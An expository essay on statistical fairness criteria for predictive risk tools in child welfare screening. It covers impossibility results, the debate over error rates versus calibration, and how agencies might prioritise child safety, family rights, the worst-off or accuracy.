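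Kleinberg and colleagues proved this for a single set of scores. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, separated the score from the decision that staff base on it and showed that a calibrated score can sometimes produce equal error rates at one particular threshold. In the example, suppose the county uses group A's original flags and the flags in the last row of the table for group B. It gives flagged children a score of 50 percent in group A and 31 percent in group B, and unflagged children 11 percent and 5 percent. These scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 25 percent for everyone yields an FPR of 15 percent and an FNR of 40 percent in both groups.

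Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and removed the difference in error rates between groups while keeping the scores calibrated. However, the positive predictive values still have to differ, and the method discards information that staff might want. It also works only when the data are informative enough, so an agency using it might have to collect more information about each family, which would reduce the family's privacy.

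### Why equal selection rates do not help

Flagging the same share of each group also conflicts with the other criteria. A tool's selection rate is the share of people it flags correctly plus the share it flags wrongly, or *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR. If both error rates are equal across groups, the selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). With group A's original error rates applied to both groups, the 10-point gap in base rates is multiplied by 0.45, so the tool flags 24 percent of group A and 19.5 percent of group B, a difference of 4.5 points. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool flags safe and endangered children at the same rate, which would make it no better than random selection.

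Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) illustrate that last case in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* with an imaginary bank that sorts mortgage applications. The bank passes 30 percent of reliable borrowers and 30 percent of unreliable ones in both age groups. This meets both criteria but does not help the bank predict who will repay. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, note that legal frameworks often rely on equal selection rates because this criterion does not require reliable data on outcomes. They recommend checking for unequal base rates first.

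Equal selection rates can coexist with equal PPV, but the tool then finds a smaller share of the endangered children in the group with the higher base rate. If the county flagged 120 children in each group and half of the flags were correct, it would find 60 endangered children in each, which is 60 percent of those in group B but only 30 percent of those in group A. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that, in general, the shares found must be inversely proportional to the base rates.

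### How close a tool can come

Most agencies would accept approximate equality. How close they can get depends first on the gap in base rates. If group B's base rate were 18 percent instead of 10, a tool with a PPV of 50 percent and an FNR of 40 percent in both groups would have false positive rates of 15 and 13.2 percent, a difference few people would find seriously objectionable.

The more the groups' base rates differ, the harder it is to meet all the conditions even approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the score predicts almost perfectly. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (2017) reaches a similar result for yes-or-no decisions by comparing ratios. In the example, the odds of danger are 2.25 times as high in group A as in group B. By Chouldechova's formula, differences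 in FPR, 1 − FNR, PPV and 1 − PPV must together account for that factor, so at least one of these four quantities must differ between the groups by a factor of 1.22 or more.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that would keep the gaps between two groups within a chosen tolerance, measured in percentage points. They found combinations with no gaps only where the base rates were equal, but many within a five-point tolerance, even where the base rates differed by almost 20 points. They regard base rate gaps of 10 to 15 points as common and a five-point tolerance as reasonable in many settings.

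This is good news mainly for tools that predict common outcomes. Bell and colleagues found more workable combinations for base rates of 40 and 50 percent than for 10 and 20 percent, and base rates in child welfare tend to be low, like the AFST's 21 percent. A five-point tolerance also allows large relative differences when the rates are small. Suppose the tool has an FNR of 60 percent in both groups, with 60 needless flags in group A and 27 in group B. The false positive rates are then 7.5 and 3 percent, and the PPVs are 57 and 60 percent. Every gap is under five points, but a safe family in group A is two and a half times as likely to get a needless flag as one in group B, which is a larger ratio than the one ProPublica objected to.

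Bell and colleagues also tested the idea on five real datasets. In American employment data, where the base rates for men and women were both near 46 percent, they could meet the criteria whatever share of people they selected. In results from a Ukrainian-language school test, where the rates were 4 percent for girls and 11 percent for boys, they could not meet the criteria at any share. But the procedure selected people using their known outcomes, so a success showed only that an acceptable selection existed. Building a tool that could find those people in advance is harder.

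Dividing people into finer groups makes the task even harder. If a county compares Black girls, Black boys, white girls and white boys, the largest gap in base rates will be at least as big as the gap between Black and white children overall, and usually bigger.

### Longer checklists and changing behaviour

Two papers from 2026 extend the theory. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, no useful score can satisfy any two of the three main definitions of fairness unless it is perfect. These definitions are equal selection rates at every threshold, equal error rates at every threshold, and scores that mean the same thing in both groups. They also show that, for a given amount of predictive power, the unfairness a designer must accept, counting gaps in both selection rates and error rates, grows in proportion to the gap in base rates.

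Their main theorem applies to any finite list of fairness criteria. If the data for two groups differ in some way, even with equal base rates, a tool can meet every criterion on the list and still fail one that nobody included. An auditor therefore can't certify a tool as fair by checking it against a list. Some of these failures may be unimportant, because the theorem counts almost any comparison of averages as a criterion, including many that would matter to no one. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that designers should choose criteria deliberately for the people a tool affects, but they don't say which ones an agency should choose.

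*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) questions the assumption that base rates are fixed. In the paper's model, people decide whether to comply with a rule by weighing the burden of compliance against the chance of a favourable decision and its value to them. An institution can first equalise the error rates and then adjust the rewards or penalties until both groups comply equally often. The base rates are then the same, so equal error rates and equal PPV can hold together.

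However, the same decision may have to carry different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty show that this is unavoidable when compliance is harder across the board for one group. An agency would have to give that group a larger reward for a favourable decision or a heavier penalty for an unfavourable one.

The model suits tax or benefit rules, where people can respond to the prospect of being checked. Penn and Patty exclude behaviour that is fixed or already in the past, which rules out much of the information a child welfare tool uses. A father can't respond to new county incentives by undoing an old jail term, and a family can't simply choose to stop being poor.

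### When the records are biased

All of these results hold for any set of recorded outcomes, accurate or not, but a tool that is fair according to the records may be unfair in fact. Chouldechova raises this problem for COMPAS, whose evaluators wanted to know who reoffended but could see only whom the police had caught. She cites federal figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught than those in another, a comparison of error rates can mislead.

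Child welfare records may have the same weakness. Suppose 150 children in each group of 1,000 are in danger, but teachers, investigators and judges act more readily against families in group A. Courts remove 200 children in group A and 100 in group B. A score calibrated to removals will average 20 percent in group A and 10 percent in group B, so it will overstate the danger in group A and understate it in group B. It will still pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same removal records.

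Since the true base rates in this case are equal, neither theorem rules out a tool that meets all the criteria with respect to actual danger. But the county has no list of the children who are in danger, so it could not confidently build such a tool or check whether a tool meets the criteria. Poverty may instead expose children in group A to more danger, in which case the base rates differ and the criteria do conflict. The county could not use the removal figures to tell which case it faces, because they would look the same in both.

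Adjusting the data until the groups' recorded base rates match can still leave a disparity between them. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues did this with hiring data. By the usual measures, the groups then appeared to be at parity. When the researchers used data from an audit study, which tests employers with applicants who are alike except for their group, they still found an absolute disparity of about 10 percent.

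## Which statistical criterion deserves weight

An agency can't meet every fairness criterion at once, but it may not need to. If some criteria have little to do with fairness, violating them isn't a flaw in a tool, and part of the conflict disappears. The debate is mostly about the two measures from the COMPAS dispute. People disagree about whether it matters morally if a tool's error rates differ between groups, as ProPublica assumed, or only whether a score means the same thing for everyone.

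### Hellman: error rates as a warning sign

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, begins by distinguishing what to believe from what to do. The right action depends on how bad each error would be as well as on the evidence. For example, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby has been sleeping. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but still recommends the injections, because untreated rabies is fatal. Likewise, a juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one.

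Hellman, a law professor, argues that equal predictive value (flags and non-flags that are equally reliable for both groups) mainly helps officials decide how far to trust a score. Fairness usually concerns how people are treated, so she focuses on errors instead. She imagines a medical test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues. A positive result is right about three quarters of the time in both groups. But the test wrongly flags 59 percent of healthy Greens and 8 percent of healthy Blues, and it misses 9 percent of sick Greens and 58 percent of sick Blues. A parole tool with these error rates would err towards detaining Greens and releasing Blues.

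Her preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which she thinks should be the same for both groups. Here it is about 6.5 for Greens and 0.14 for Blues. Her argument has three steps:

1. A rule for acting under uncertainty can be stated as a required level of confidence or as an acceptable balance between the two errors.
2. Requiring less confidence to convict Black defendants than white ones would be unequal treatment by race.
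3. Accepting a different balance of errors for Black defendants is therefore unequal treatment too.

However, the two ways of stating a rule match only for people about whom the evidence is equally strong. A tool's error rates cover everyone, including people whose cases are clear. If one group contains more high-risk people, it will usually have more false positives even when officials require the same confidence for all. Hellman accepts this, so she claims only that an unequal ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness. An agency that finds one should check its data for bias and ask whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. A parole board compounds an injustice if it counts an inmate's childhood abuse against him because abused people reoffend more often.

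The ratio is the same for a group with error rates of 20 and 40 percent as for a group with rates of 10 and 20 percent, even though the tool makes both errors twice as often in the first group. It is also unclear how much the warning adds, since an agency that knows its base rates differ already has a reason to ask why. Hellman answers that error rates show how the difference affects people, which makes it more important to get the data right. That justifies spending money on better data but not moving a threshold. She proposes making tools more accurate, and would let them use race to decide which other facts to count. Unstable housing, for instance, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones.

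### Long: no reason to prefer the other group

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) defends calibration and rejects equal false positive rates. He first shows how a misleading score leads to unequal treatment. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 percent for Black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would be wrong about 20 percent of the white defendants and 40 percent of the Black defendants, which has the same effect as openly setting a lower bar for detaining Black defendants. This weakens Hellman's division between belief and action, since officials act on what they believe a score means. Hellman might not object to the example, because she allows that inaccuracy can be unfair when it works against one group.

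Long's main argument uses the example of a teacher who grades two classes of 30 students. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrong, and 20 in Section 2, four of them wrong, so her Bs are correct 80 percent of the time in both sections. But the false positive rate, the share of A papers that get a B, is 10 percent in Section 1 (2 of 20) and 40 percent in Section 2 (4 of 10). Filbert, who wrote an A paper in Section 2 and got a B, complains that his section made him four times as likely to be misgraded.

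Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section. He reasons as follows:

1. A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives people no such reason, they have no complaint of procedural unfairness based on it.
3. If nobody in the group has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

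The argument depends mostly on the claim about preference. Long puts Filbert's risk at 20 percent in either section because that is the chance that any given B is wrong. But Filbert knows that he wrote an A paper, and A papers fared much worse in Section 2. Whether he should want to move depends on why. If the teacher judges each paper only on its content, the A papers in Section 2 must have looked weaker on average, and Filbert's would have got the same B in Section 1. If knowing the section influenced her, he has good reason to want to move. The false positive rates are the same under either explanation, so we can't tell from them whether he has been wronged.

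It is harder to imagine changing someone's race while holding everything else fixed. A Black father with a jail record might have had no record if he had been white, because the police might have treated him differently. So he has a reason to prefer being in the other group. But his complaint is about the policing and the county's use of the record, and he would have it even if the tool's false positive rates were equal.

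Long also argues from cases where a flag brings a benefit. Suppose a court gave cash to everyone at high risk of rearrest. With COMPAS scores, Black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate, and equalising the rates would mean raising their threshold. The court would then refuse money to some Black defendants while paying white defendants with the same risk. If unequal false positive rates were unfair in themselves, the court would have at least some fairness-based reason to do this, but Long sees none.

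He also explains that equal false positive rates seem attractive because they resemble a fair lottery. If an organiser knew that 150 people were fit for a caving trip but had only 120 places, each of them should have the same one-in-five chance of missing out, whatever their sex. But such a lottery is possible only if the organiser knows who is fit to go, and a call screener doesn't know which families are safe.

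Long allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If needless detentions are concentrated in one community, each additional one may do more damage, which would justify a higher threshold for detention there. The same reasoning applies to child welfare if frequent investigations make parents afraid to ask a school or clinic for help. The harm would be the reason for the higher threshold, so an agency would have to study it directly.

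### Hedden: people, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and tests 11 criteria against one imaginary case. Each person randomly receives a biased coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to Room A or Room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

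The table shows one way the coins might fall, assuming that they land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
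| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, yet every rate in the lower four rows differs. The algorithm violates 10 of the 11 criteria and meets only calibration within groups. Hedden argues that if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. The coin-reading algorithm is perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and uses the one fact that matters, so fairness requires none of the 10 criteria it violates.

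Calibration passes this test, but that doesn't prove that fairness requires it. Hedden's argument for calibration is that a score should be equally good evidence about a person whichever group they belong to. He doubts that calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that violations of the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness. His claim covers only unfairness to individuals because of their group. An algorithm that is fair in this sense can still do harm when people use it, and he thinks unavoidable harm is sometimes a good reason to change or stop using the algorithm.

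One variation of the coin example is relevant to the common practice of keeping race out of a model. In it, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in Room A land heads 10 percent of the time and those in Room B 30 percent. A calibrated algorithm must then use the room to make its predictions. If fairness required both calibration and blindness to group membership, no algorithm could be fair in this case. Hedden would rather drop the blindness requirement.

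### Why the spread of risk matters

Room A has more clear cases, with coins far from 0.5, so the algorithm makes fewer mistakes there. Hedden credits Ian Ayres with first discussing this problem, known as infra-marginality, and Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel with bringing it into the debate about algorithms. On their view, a fair tool treats borderline cases alike, so that the least risky person it flags is equally risky in each group. Error rates also depend on the people who are far from borderline.

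The same thing can happen in child welfare. Imagine two districts, each with 1,000 children, 200 of whom are in danger. The scores are calibrated in both districts, and the county flags every child with a score of 25 percent or more.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 250 children at 50%, 750 at 10% | 500 children at 30%, 500 at 10% |
| Needless flags | 125 of 800 safe children (16%) | 350 of 800 (44%) |
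| Endangered children missed | 75 of 200 (38%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 30% |

A safe child in South is almost three times as likely to be flagged as one in North, even though both districts have the same threshold and base rate. If the county raises the threshold to 40 percent, nothing changes in North, but the county no longer flags anyone in South. South's false positive rate falls to zero, below North's, and its false negative rate rises to 100 percent, though no child's risk has changed.

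Under a calibrated score and a uniform threshold, the group with the higher base rate can have the lower false positive rate, depending on how risk is spread within each group. For example, if four more people with coins labelled 0.75 join Hedden's Room A, its base rate rises to 54 percent, above Room B's 50, but its false positive rate is 36 percent, below Room B's 40. Long is therefore wrong to write that the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Long's argument against equalising the rates still holds, but it should refer to the group with the higher false positive rate, regardless of base rate.

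The agency can itself cause the spread of scores. Suppose that, of the 500 southern children scored at 30 percent, 250 are really at 50 percent and 250 at 10 percent, but the county can't tell them apart because it holds poorer records on southern families. With better records, South would look exactly like North, and 225 safe children would no longer be flagged. A calibration test would not reveal the problem, since the scores are calibrated both before and after the records improve. The unequal error rates would at least have given the county a reason to investigate, as Hellman recommends. Long recognises this kind of complaint, since he says that people can object to a procedure that exposes them to more error than necessary.

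### Replies to the coin example

Hedden accepts that rooms differ from races in that room membership isn't socially constructed, has never been a basis for oppression and doesn't affect how a coin lands. He replies that one counterexample is still enough to show that fairness in general doesn't require a criterion. That is correct, but it leaves open the narrower claim that fairness requires equal error rates for groups with a history of mistreatment. Anyone defending that claim would have to explain what the history adds. Hellman's answer is that it makes biased records and compounded injustice more likely, which again supports using error rates as evidence.

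Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, draw a different distinction, between predictions based on the individual and predictions based on other people. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, and someone could establish it by tossing the coin a thousand times. A child's next two years happen only once, so a screening tool has to rely on what happened to other children. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging people by the behaviour of others is wrong unless something outweighs people's claim to be treated as individuals. They give the example of a car insurer that could set a driver's premium from her own driving record or from the records of many drivers, some of them similar to her.

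Preventing a serious harm might justify such predictions, but perhaps only if the burden of errors falls proportionately on different groups. In that case, a criterion such as equal error rates might be necessary after all. Viganò and colleagues argue only that Hedden hasn't ruled this out, and they don't claim to know which criterion would be necessary.

The distinction is relevant to the AFST because, although most of its variables describe the family itself, its developers derived the weights from thousands of other children's records. But a second version of Hedden's case weakens the reply. If any calibrated algorithm predicts real behaviour, such as reoffending, from any set of features, and the people are then assigned to rooms at random, the error rates may still differ between the rooms, even though nobody has been wronged because of their room. Predicting from other people's data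 may be objectionable, but that alone doesn't make unequal error rates unfair. Viganò and colleagues also need the groups to matter morally, which brings back the objection that rooms are not comparable to races.

Other critics question calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen observes that people don't treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and he sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. This shows that the criterion is less intuitive than its defenders suppose, though employers seldom have the figures that would reveal poor calibration. Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that breaking calibration is unfair in some cases but not others, depending on how the scores affect people's interests.

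Developers may also achieve calibration with very little effort. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, proved that in many settings ordinary training produces scores calibrated by group. They also proved that as a score approaches the best possible prediction, it violates equal error rates and equal selection rates more strongly. An agency that reports only that its tool is calibrated may therefore have done nothing about fairness. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition, spanning, that keeps some of calibration's useful properties and can be met at the same time as equal error rates.

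### Beigang: two questions instead of one

In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) thinks the search for a single criterion is a mistake. He divides a decision system into a predictive model and a decision function. The model estimates a probability from facts about a person, and the decision function combines that probability with the value of each possible result to choose an action. For example, a bank first estimates the chance that an applicant will default and then decides whether to lend.

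A prediction aims at accuracy and is unfair if it contains systematic errors about a particular group. A decision distributes something, such as loans or investigations, and is unfair if the distribution conflicts with principles of justice. Beigang says that asking whether a decision is accurate makes as little sense as asking how useful a prediction is.

Scholars disagree about whether a prediction model can be unfair in itself. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) argue that it cannot, and that only its use in a particular context can be unfair. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, hold that predictions are subject to their own standard of justice, apart from the decisions people make with them.

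Beigang's division is useful to a child welfare agency because the same probability can support very different actions. A county might calibrate its scores for every group and then decide separately when to investigate and when to offer help. The conflict remains, however, because a county that also wants equal false positive rates will usually need different thresholds for different groups, and families with the same estimated risk will then be treated differently. The disagreement is then about how to distribute investigations, which parents and officials can at least discuss without knowing statistics.

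### When a flag can help or harm

In a bail hearing, being wrongly labelled high-risk fairly clearly harms a person. The effect of being wrongly flagged by a child welfare tool is less clear. Purdy and Glass (2020), in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a tool they built at Oregon's Department of Human Services to predict whether a child returned from foster care will have to go back. A high score may bring the family extra resources or extra scrutiny, so a wrongly flagged family might gain a few months of support or wait longer to get a child home.

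Long gives a formula for the threshold that takes such differences into account. Let TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the values of a true positive, a false positive, a true negative and a false negative. An agency should flag a case when the probability of the outcome is above

(TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

If a needless investigation has a value of −1, a missed case −4 and the two correct results 0, the formula gives the same 20 percent threshold as the simpler rule that counts only errors. If investigating a family whose child is in danger also does harm, perhaps because foster care disrupts the child's life, the value of a true positive might be −2, which raises the threshold to 33 percent. If the intervention is as bad for the child as the danger, the threshold reaches 100 percent, and the agency should never flag anyone. But if a flag brings a voluntary service that even families without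 serious problems find useful, a false positive is better than a true negative. The threshold falls below zero, so the agency should offer the service to everyone it can afford to help.

The moral importance of equal false positive rates in child welfare therefore depends on what happens to flagged families. If a flag leads to a compulsory investigation, a higher rate in one group suggests that its safe families bear more of the burden of unnecessary investigations. In a voluntary programme such as Hello Baby, a higher rate may mean that more of them get a case manager, and parents are more likely to object to a high false negative rate. When some flagged families receive help with rent and others receive monitoring, the agency can't tell from the error rates which group is better off. It has to find out what happened to the flagged families in each group.

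The values can also differ between groups. If investigations do more harm to Black families than to white families at the same risk, because they more often end in an unnecessary removal, Long's reasoning supports a higher threshold for investigating Black families. The size of the increase would depend on the extra harm, not on the gap in false positive rates.

### When the target is the agency's own decision

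Hedden's coins are correctly labeled, and predictions don't affect how they land. The AFST, however, predicts a child's removal, which happens only after the county investigates and a court acts. The Oregon tool counts a reunification as a failure if the child returns to substitute care for at least 14 days within a year, and that return also depends on what officials decide.

This undermines calibration as a test of fairness. If courts remove endangered children more readily from one group than from another, the same score indicates less danger in the first group, even though the score is still calibrated to removals. Long makes the same concession about COMPAS, which predicts rearrest. If judges read its scores as the chance of committing a crime and the police arrest some groups more readily, the scores are miscalibrated for the judges' purpose.

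The error rates are flawed too. A flagged family counts as a false positive if an investigation made its home safe without a removal, and an overlooked child can count as a true negative, because officials are unlikely to discover danger in a family that nobody investigates. Equalising these rates may therefore not give families any equality that matters to them.

Hedden still shows that unequal error rates don't by themselves prove a tool unfair, and Long still shows that equalising them can mean treating families with the same risk differently. Their case for calibration holds only as a demand that equal scores mean equal danger, which removal records can't establish. Long's threshold formula has the same limitation, because it requires the probability of harm, and the tool estimates the probability of removal. Beigang's two questions remain worth asking, but they are harder to separate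 because the data behind the prediction record earlier decisions about whom to investigate and whose children to remove.

Hellman's advice holds up best because she already treats the statistics as a reason to examine the records. A county that followed it would ask, for instance, whether a mother scores higher because she was in foster care as a child. But it could not take equal error rates as reassurance. If investigators are harsher towards one group and the tool predicts their decisions equally well for everyone, the error rates may still be equal.

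## Whether one value should come first

Every threshold so far has depended on someone's view of how much worse it is to miss a child in danger than to investigate a safe family. An agency could avoid that judgment if one value always came first. Some people would put child safety first, while others would choose family rights, the interests of the worst-off, or accuracy. Still others think no value can always come first, so officials have to weigh them all in each case.

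### Child safety first

The argument for putting safety first is that an abused child may die or never recover, while a family whose child is safe usually gets over an investigation. In the strict version, safety has lexical priority, meaning that other values count only when two options are equally safe. John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, compares this to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letters matter only if the first letters match.

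Lexical priority makes a missed case infinitely worse than a needless investigation, so *k* in the earlier formula, 1/(1 + *k*), becomes infinite and the threshold falls to zero. The county would have to investigate every report unless it was certain that the visit could not make a child safer.

Suppose the county could open 10,000 more investigations a year, almost all of safe families, and that this would spare one child serious harm every hundred years. Strict priority for child safety requires the county to open them. It sets no limit on needless investigations as long as they make children any safer, because privacy and family life count only when two policies are equally safe, which almost never happens.

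A defender can reply that so many investigations would make children less safe. Investigators would have less time for the worst cases, and frightened parents might avoid clinics and schools. These effects would keep a county from investigating anywhere near every family. But the reply limits investigations only because of their effect on safety. If software let the county monitor every home cheaply and without anyone noticing, the reply would fail, and the families' objection to being watched would still carry no weight.

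Rawls argues that a principle can come first in a lexical order only if it makes definite demands that a society can meet, because otherwise the later principles would never apply. He puts equal basic liberties first, which he thinks a society can secure. Safety is different because a society can nearly always reduce a risk a little further. Rawls accepts that even a lexical order of his own principles "cannot be strictly correct" in general, and he offers it as an approximation for certain conditions.

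### A threshold for the priority

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that giving one value strict priority over others may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when the reason to act on that value only probably applies. For example, if the duty to protect a child applied only when danger was certain, it would never affect a decision about a hotline call, but if it applied at any level of risk, an agency could never stop investigating.

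The usual solution is to set a threshold between these extremes. Safety might take priority when the chance of serious harm is 1 percent or more, while officials could consider other values below that level. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends lexical priority in this way, by setting aside small enough risks. Another version drops the priority when protecting one child would require more than, say, 1,000 needless investigations.

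Allegheny County once had a rule of this limited kind. Its Department of Human Services explains that staff had to visit before screening out a General Protective Services report on a household with a child of six or younger, because most deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment occur at those ages. The rule meets Rawls's condition, since the county could make these visits and still let other values decide the remaining cases. When the county introduced the AFST, it lowered the age to three and also required a visit on a family's fourth report in two years if no one had investigated the earlier ones.

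A threshold on risk leads to Huemer's paradox. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and two reports each carry a 0.6 percent chance of serious harm. The county may screen out either report but not both, because the chance that at least one of the children comes to harm is about 1.2 percent. If it screens out 1,000 reports a year at 0.1 percent each, the chance of at least one serious harm is 63 percent. Whether the county has done wrong depends on whether one measures risk per report or per year, and the priority view gives no reason to prefer either.

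Choosing a threshold of 1 percent also requires comparing harms, because a lower threshold means more needless investigations and a higher one means more missed children. An agency would reach the same threshold by deciding that a missed case is 99 times as bad as a needless investigation. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) raises a related difficulty. If some amount of benefit can outweigh a small risk, it seems that a larger amount should outweigh a larger risk. For example, if sparing a family an ordinary investigation justifies accepting a risk of 0.9 percent, then sparing another family an unusually damaging one should justify accepting 1.1 percent.

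Defenders can answer that officials do this weighing once, in advance, so that a supervisor in a busy week can't trade a child's safety for a shorter queue. That is a good practical reason for a firm rule, but it doesn't show that safety outranks other values. Officials can also change the rule later, as Allegheny did when it lowered the age threshold from six to three, although four-year-olds were presumably in no less danger than before.

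Some philosophers avoid choosing a percentage by asking how abnormal a harm would be instead of how likely it is. A screening tool could not apply that test because it estimates only probability.

### Family rights as limits

People who treat family rights as limits, rather than as values to be weighed, believe the state may not take a child from her parents until it has proved, to a set standard, that she is in danger. Until then, they think no gain in safety justifies removing her.

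If a tool identifies 100 children, each with a 40 percent chance of serious harm at home, removing all of them would protect about 40. A court that respects the limit would remove none of them based on the score, because the chance of harm in each home is below 50 percent. Criminal courts reason the same way and don't jail 100 suspects just because 40 of them are probably guilty.

One objection is that the 40 children also have rights. The usual reply is that it is worse for the state to break up a safe family than to fail to prevent harm by a parent. In their ethical review of the AFST, Dare and Gambrill list this tendency to see failures to act as less harmful than actions among the errors that distort professional judgement.

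A defender of family rights would call it a moral principle. That may be right for a bystander, but it is harder to maintain for an agency whose job is to protect children. *General comment No. 14* (2013) counts a welfare authority's failure to protect a child from abuse as an action. The comment is guidance from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the experts who monitor the UN treaty on children's rights.

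It is also hard to say which risks people have a right against. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* discusses someone whose toast-making creates a chance, on the order of one in billions, that a neighbour will die in a fire. The neighbour has no right to stop them, so perhaps people have rights only against risks above some threshold. Courts make mistakes too, so any system that ever removes children exposes safe families to some risk of wrongful removal. Families can at most have a right against removal without adequate proof.

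Someone must then decide how much proof is enough. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the US Supreme Court required "clear and convincing evidence" before a state ends parental rights. The court described a standard of proof as a judgement about how to divide the risk of error between the two sides. So setting this limit also requires weighing competing interests, although a court does this in public and officials can't revise the result for a particular family.

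A strict demand for proof at the hotline would be self-defeating, because the agency obtains evidence by investigating. A weaker rule could require a specific allegation before anyone looks into a family. Unlike Birth Match, the AFST meets that requirement, and Dare and Gambrill rely on this. They accept that meaningful consent to the use of the records is difficult, perhaps impossible, to obtain, but think a call provides at least some grounds for further inquiry.

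### The worst-off first

Rawls puts liberty first, but his second principle gives priority to a group of people rather than to a value. In its final wording, reproduced in Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice*, social and economic inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". The underlying rule, called maximin, is to choose the option under which the worst-off group fares best.

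Rawls meant his principles for the main institutions of a society, so using them to design a hotline tool goes beyond what he intended. They are attractive because officials would need to ask only how one group would fare, rather than balance every group's interests.

Suppose a county is choosing between narrow and wide screening for three equal-sized groups of children. The table gives each group's average well-being on an invented scale from 0 to 100.

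| | Children in serious danger | Safe children in often-investigated families | Other children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow screening | 20 | 70 | 90 | 180 |
| Wide screening | 22 | 50 | 90 | 162 |

Maximin favours wide screening, which raises the worst-off group from 20 points to 22, even though the second group loses 20. It would still favour wide screening if the gain were only a tenth of a point. Maximin therefore has the same problem as strict priority for safety, but with groups of people instead of values.

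Prioritarianism, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view, avoids this problem. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still matter more. One way to calculate this is to add up the square roots of the scores, so that each extra point counts for less as a person's score rises. Narrow screening then has the higher total, 22.3 to 21.2.

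If wide screening raised the endangered children to 35 instead of 22, it would have the higher sum of square roots (22.5 against 22.3), although narrow screening would still have the higher total (180 against 175). Prioritarians therefore weigh the interests of different people, and have to decide how quickly the extra weight declines. With a steep enough decline, wide screening would rank higher even on the figures in the original table.

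Both views also require an agency to identify the worst-off, and much of the disagreement in child welfare is about who they are. They might be abused children nobody has noticed, children a court has wrongly placed in foster care, or the poorest families. The first choice favours more investigations, the second favours fewer, and the third favours help with rent and food rather than a change in the number of investigations. Rawls concedes that his own specification of the least advantaged group is not very exact.

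### Accuracy first

Dare and Gambrill (2017) came close to putting accuracy first. They wrote that it is "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument. They argue as follows:

1. Call screeners already decide which families to investigate and already make mistakes, so the fair comparison is between the tool and current practice.
2. Predictive models make fewer errors than either manual questionnaires or experienced professionals.
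3. Fewer errors mean fewer safe families under suspicion and fewer children left in danger.
4. An agency therefore needs a good reason to use anything less accurate.

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services quoted the accuracy argument with approval in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) and described the reviewers as an independent team. But both reviewers belonged to the consortium that had won the contract to develop the tool, according to the county's own account of the project. This doesn't refute their argument, but it makes the review weaker as outside approval.

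The first step is sound, because a tool with a 16 percent false positive rate may still be an improvement if the screeners' rate was higher. The third step holds only when the more accurate tool makes fewer errors of both kinds. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reported children are in danger. One tool misses 80 of them and flags 160 safe children, making 240 errors in total. Another misses 120 and flags 60 safe children, making 180. The second tool is more accurate, but it misses 40 more children in danger. If a missed child is four times as bad as a needless flag, counting each missed child as four errors gives the first tool a total of 480 and the second 540, so the first does less harm.

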